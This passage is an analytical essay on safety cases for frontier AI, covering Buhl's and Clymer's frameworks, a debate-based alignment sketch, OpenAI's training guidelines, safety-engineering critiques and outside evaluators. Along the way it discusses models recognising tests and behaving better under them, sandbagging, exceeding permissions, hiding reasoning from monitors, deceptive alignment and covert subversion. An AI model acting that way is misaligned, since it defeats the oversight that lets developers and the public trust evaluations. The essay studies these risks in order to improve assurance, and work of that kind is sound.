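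They also divide risk into three bands, an approach borrowed from other industries. Risks in the top band are unacceptable. In the middle band, the developer must take every reasonable precaution, and risks in the bottom band need no further work. A gatekeeper could give a risk in the middle band a REVISE until the developer has taken those precautions.

Clymer and colleagues had already sorted the possible arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases* (2024).

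| Argument | What the developer has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably doesn't |
| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that it won't |

Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments until models became too capable for them. This has already happened for cyberattacks, since OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for making the other three arguments. Buhl and colleagues concluded that companies shouldn't deploy a sufficiently advanced model until someone can write an adequate safety case for it.

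Buhl and colleagues also asked whether a regulator should demand safety cases or set specific rules. Rules are easier for outsiders to check and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and may be wrong from the start when nobody knows which precautions work. They favour safety cases for frontier models because the technology changes quickly and the few companies involved have the resources to do the work. As the frontier advances, regulators could use what they learn from the cases to write precise rules for models at the earlier level of capability. Basing a table of thresholds on earlier safety cases in this way seems sensible.

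### The AI Security Institute and the debate sketch

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. In the institute's *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. They also list unsolved questions about how to write and use the cases.

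The institute's researchers have since drafted arguments for specific safety techniques. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a model trained by debate, a method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the better side. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, a point at which neither side could do better by arguing differently.
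2. At such a point, the model makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated share of cases.
3. With continued training during use, the error rate stays below a limit, ε.
4. A model with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument also assumes that the people who judge the debates reward correct answers reliably enough.

The last claim limits what the model can do. If ε is one in 1,000 and the model makes a million decisions a day, it could make up to 1,000 mistakes daily. The developer therefore has to show that no single mistake or likely combination of mistakes would be a disaster. That may be possible for a research assistant whose work people check, but it would be very hard for a model that controls a power grid. The sketch leaves the developer with much to prove, but a reviewer would at least know which of the four claims to challenge.

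### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to continue training a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of the aviation and nuclear industries.

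The guidelines have three main parts, as The Indian Express reported.

| Part | What OpenAI recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment training | Check the training data with AI agents and by hand, penalise models that exploit their tests, and set limits on test recognition that can block a run |
| Containment | Have partly trained models attack the isolated environments and every service they could reach, and fix the gaps they find |
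| Monitoring | Watch the agents live, alert a member of staff and pause a dangerous run automatically |

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI advises developers not to show this reasoning to the automated graders that reward the model. If graders could penalise suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. OpenAI also wants developers to keep unalterable records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

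OpenAI asks for monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all harmful actions, but such monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 percent of those but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. Staff would get about 100 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm paused the run, researchers would soon want to weaken the monitor, so a developer also needs a quick way to separate serious alarms from the rest.

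The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later release to employees and the public, although OpenAI has since required a safety review before each of those stages. They are also mostly a list of good practices. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, such a list isn't a safety case until someone explains why following the practices makes the system safe enough. OpenAI fairly presents its list only as material that a safety case should include, but that explanation is harder to produce than the list.

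Safety cases were a distant ideal in September, but by November OpenAI was describing them as a process it had already introduced. This quick progress makes it more urgent to decide what standard an acceptable case must meet.

### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the AI proposals with established safety engineering and find that the proposals have adopted the term "safety case" more than the method. All three work at York, where Goal Structuring Notation was developed, so they know the older practice well and have a professional stake in it.

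| Established practice | What they find in the AI proposals | What they recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance throughout a system's life | Arguments about release, based mainly on tests of the finished model | Evidence from design and training through to retirement |
| Hazard analysis | A focus on catastrophes, with no agreement on which hazards to include | Identify the hazards first and track each one in a log |
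| Residual risk | Acceptance of remaining risks is often only implicit | Record what remains and who has accepted it |
| Industry standards | Few shared standards from which to derive detailed requirements | Develop them, perhaps with graded safety levels like those for cars |

Their main complaint is that many AI proposals call a model safe because testers looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and didn't find it. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument.

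This criticism applies more to some proposals than to others. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions, but Buhl and colleagues tell developers to start the case before training, track warning signs after release and update the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it brief. OpenAI's later guidelines have the opposite gap, because they cover training but stop before release.

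The critics also found a template for cyber risks in which no argument connects the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence for it. The imaginary company made the same mistake when it went from 2 networks in 50 to a PASS without explaining the connection.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the argument covers the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

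Their separate example of residual risk is knowledge relevant to weapons, some of which will remain in any very large set of training data. Developers can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this is imperfect, so they also teach the model to reason about safety rules. Training on feedback may make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and someone with the authority to accept that side effect then has to name it and accept it.

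The diagram takes its evidence from published research instead of one real model's records, so it shows how to arrange an argument but not whether any developer could complete it. The paper's treatment of extreme risks is also weak. It notes that even a negligible chance of human extinction would count as infinitely severe, and suggests that the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle eases the problem. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the developer could never release anything. A regulator would have to give the harm a finite value or set a limit on its probability.

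They also object to Clymer and colleagues' idea of a "risk case" that reviewers would read beside the safety case, because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the Ministry seems to have rejected a different idea. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", while the AI researchers mean a second document that argues the opposite side. The Ministry's rejection of the new name is little reason to reject a second document.

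### Too little operating history

Critics doubt that anyone can support a safety case for a frontier model, because the model may be only a few weeks old and able to do things that no earlier model could. Nuclear inspectors and aircraft engineers, by contrast, can draw on decades of experience with similar machines.

Developers can gain experience by releasing a model in steps. OpenAI did this with its long-running model in July, when limited use by employees exposed failures that the tests had missed. The safety case for each step covers only a small group of users, and the results from that group become evidence for the next step.

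A trial among a company's own employees may be too small to rule out frequent failures after public release. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 tasks ends in a serious failure. The company can then be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such tasks is below about one in 200,000. If the public later gives the model 10 million tasks a day, there could still be up to about 50 serious failures a day at that rate. The employees' tasks may also be nothing like those a criminal would give the model.

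A trial period can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. The company should widen access gradually, and it needs separate protection against any failure it couldn't tolerate even once. The lack of history is a good reason to claim less in a safety case, but not to release the model without one, since the history would be just as short either way.

### When a model recognises the test

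Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and it may also hide what it can do. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out that it was able to deliberately underperform on capability tests. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, often recognised when outside testers were testing it.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2 percent of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If it recognises 95 percent of them, they will measure 0.1 percent. Unless the model recognises every test, they could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests it didn't recognise. But they often estimate that share from the model's written reasoning, which may not include every suspicion that it is being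 tested.

OpenAI's proposal to block a run when the model's recognition of tests passes a limit is therefore sound. Beyond some level of recognition, good behaviour in tests is almost no evidence of good behaviour in use, so the gatekeeper should treat the result as inconclusive. Developers must also not meet the limit by training the model not to mention its suspicions, because that would lower the measured figure without fixing the problem.

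More realistic tests help, but a safety case shouldn't depend on the model never recognizing a test. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need evidence from the training process and from inside the model, though in 2024 even developers lacked the understanding to provide it. A control argument is more practical for now. The developer assumes that the model may be working against it and tries to show that the safeguards would hold even if the model did its best to defeat them, so reviewers rely mainly on the safeguards.

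### Defeaters and independent challenge

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but the people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft were also supposed to do this and did not do it properly.

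A more practical remedy is to make the authors record defeaters. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Buhl and colleagues mention the idea only in a footnote, but it deserves a much larger place. The imaginary company's list could begin like this:

| Claim | Defeater | What would settle it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can rarely break into a network | Criminals can make many attempts | 20 attempts on each practice network | Open |
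| It refuses most criminals | They may reword a refused request | Two weeks of attempts by outside specialists | Closed: they got through, and staff fixed and retested the safeguard |
| It stays within its permission | It may have recognised the tests | A comparison with records of employees' use | Open |

Each entry needs to state a result that would show the authors are wrong, which makes it harder to collect only favorable evidence. The gate also needs a rule that blocks a PASS while a defeater is open if the top claim depends on the answer. If nobody can settle a defeater, the gatekeeper may still accept the risk, but only through a waiver that gives a name and a reason, and nobody may delete the entry.

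Hazard H73 on the Nimrod was in effect an open defeater, and the project team closed it by calling the risk "Tolerable". A list of defeaters therefore does little good if the people who write it are allowed to close their own entries. Someone else has to look for defeaters and decide when there is enough evidence to close them.

Buhl and colleagues want different people to write, review and attack a safety case. They admit that the most independent reviewers usually have the least time and experience with the model. An outside team could write the opposing risk case. Its job would be to find flaws, whereas a reviewer who only signs the developer's document gains little from finding one.

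OpenAI has started on something close to this. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers:

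- Training did not reward it.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims are well chosen because only the second depends directly on tests that a model might recognise. The others draw on training records, ordinary use and the model's reasoning, so the assessors can still learn something if the tests turn out to be worthless.

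The terms are less satisfactory. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they don't have the employee-level access Altman promised.

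OpenAI could also receive Apollo's reports after making the decisions they concern. To make Apollo's challenge part of its gate, OpenAI would have to record each objection in the safety case as a defeater and withhold a PASS until Apollo, rather than the team that trained the model, agreed that the evidence resolved it.
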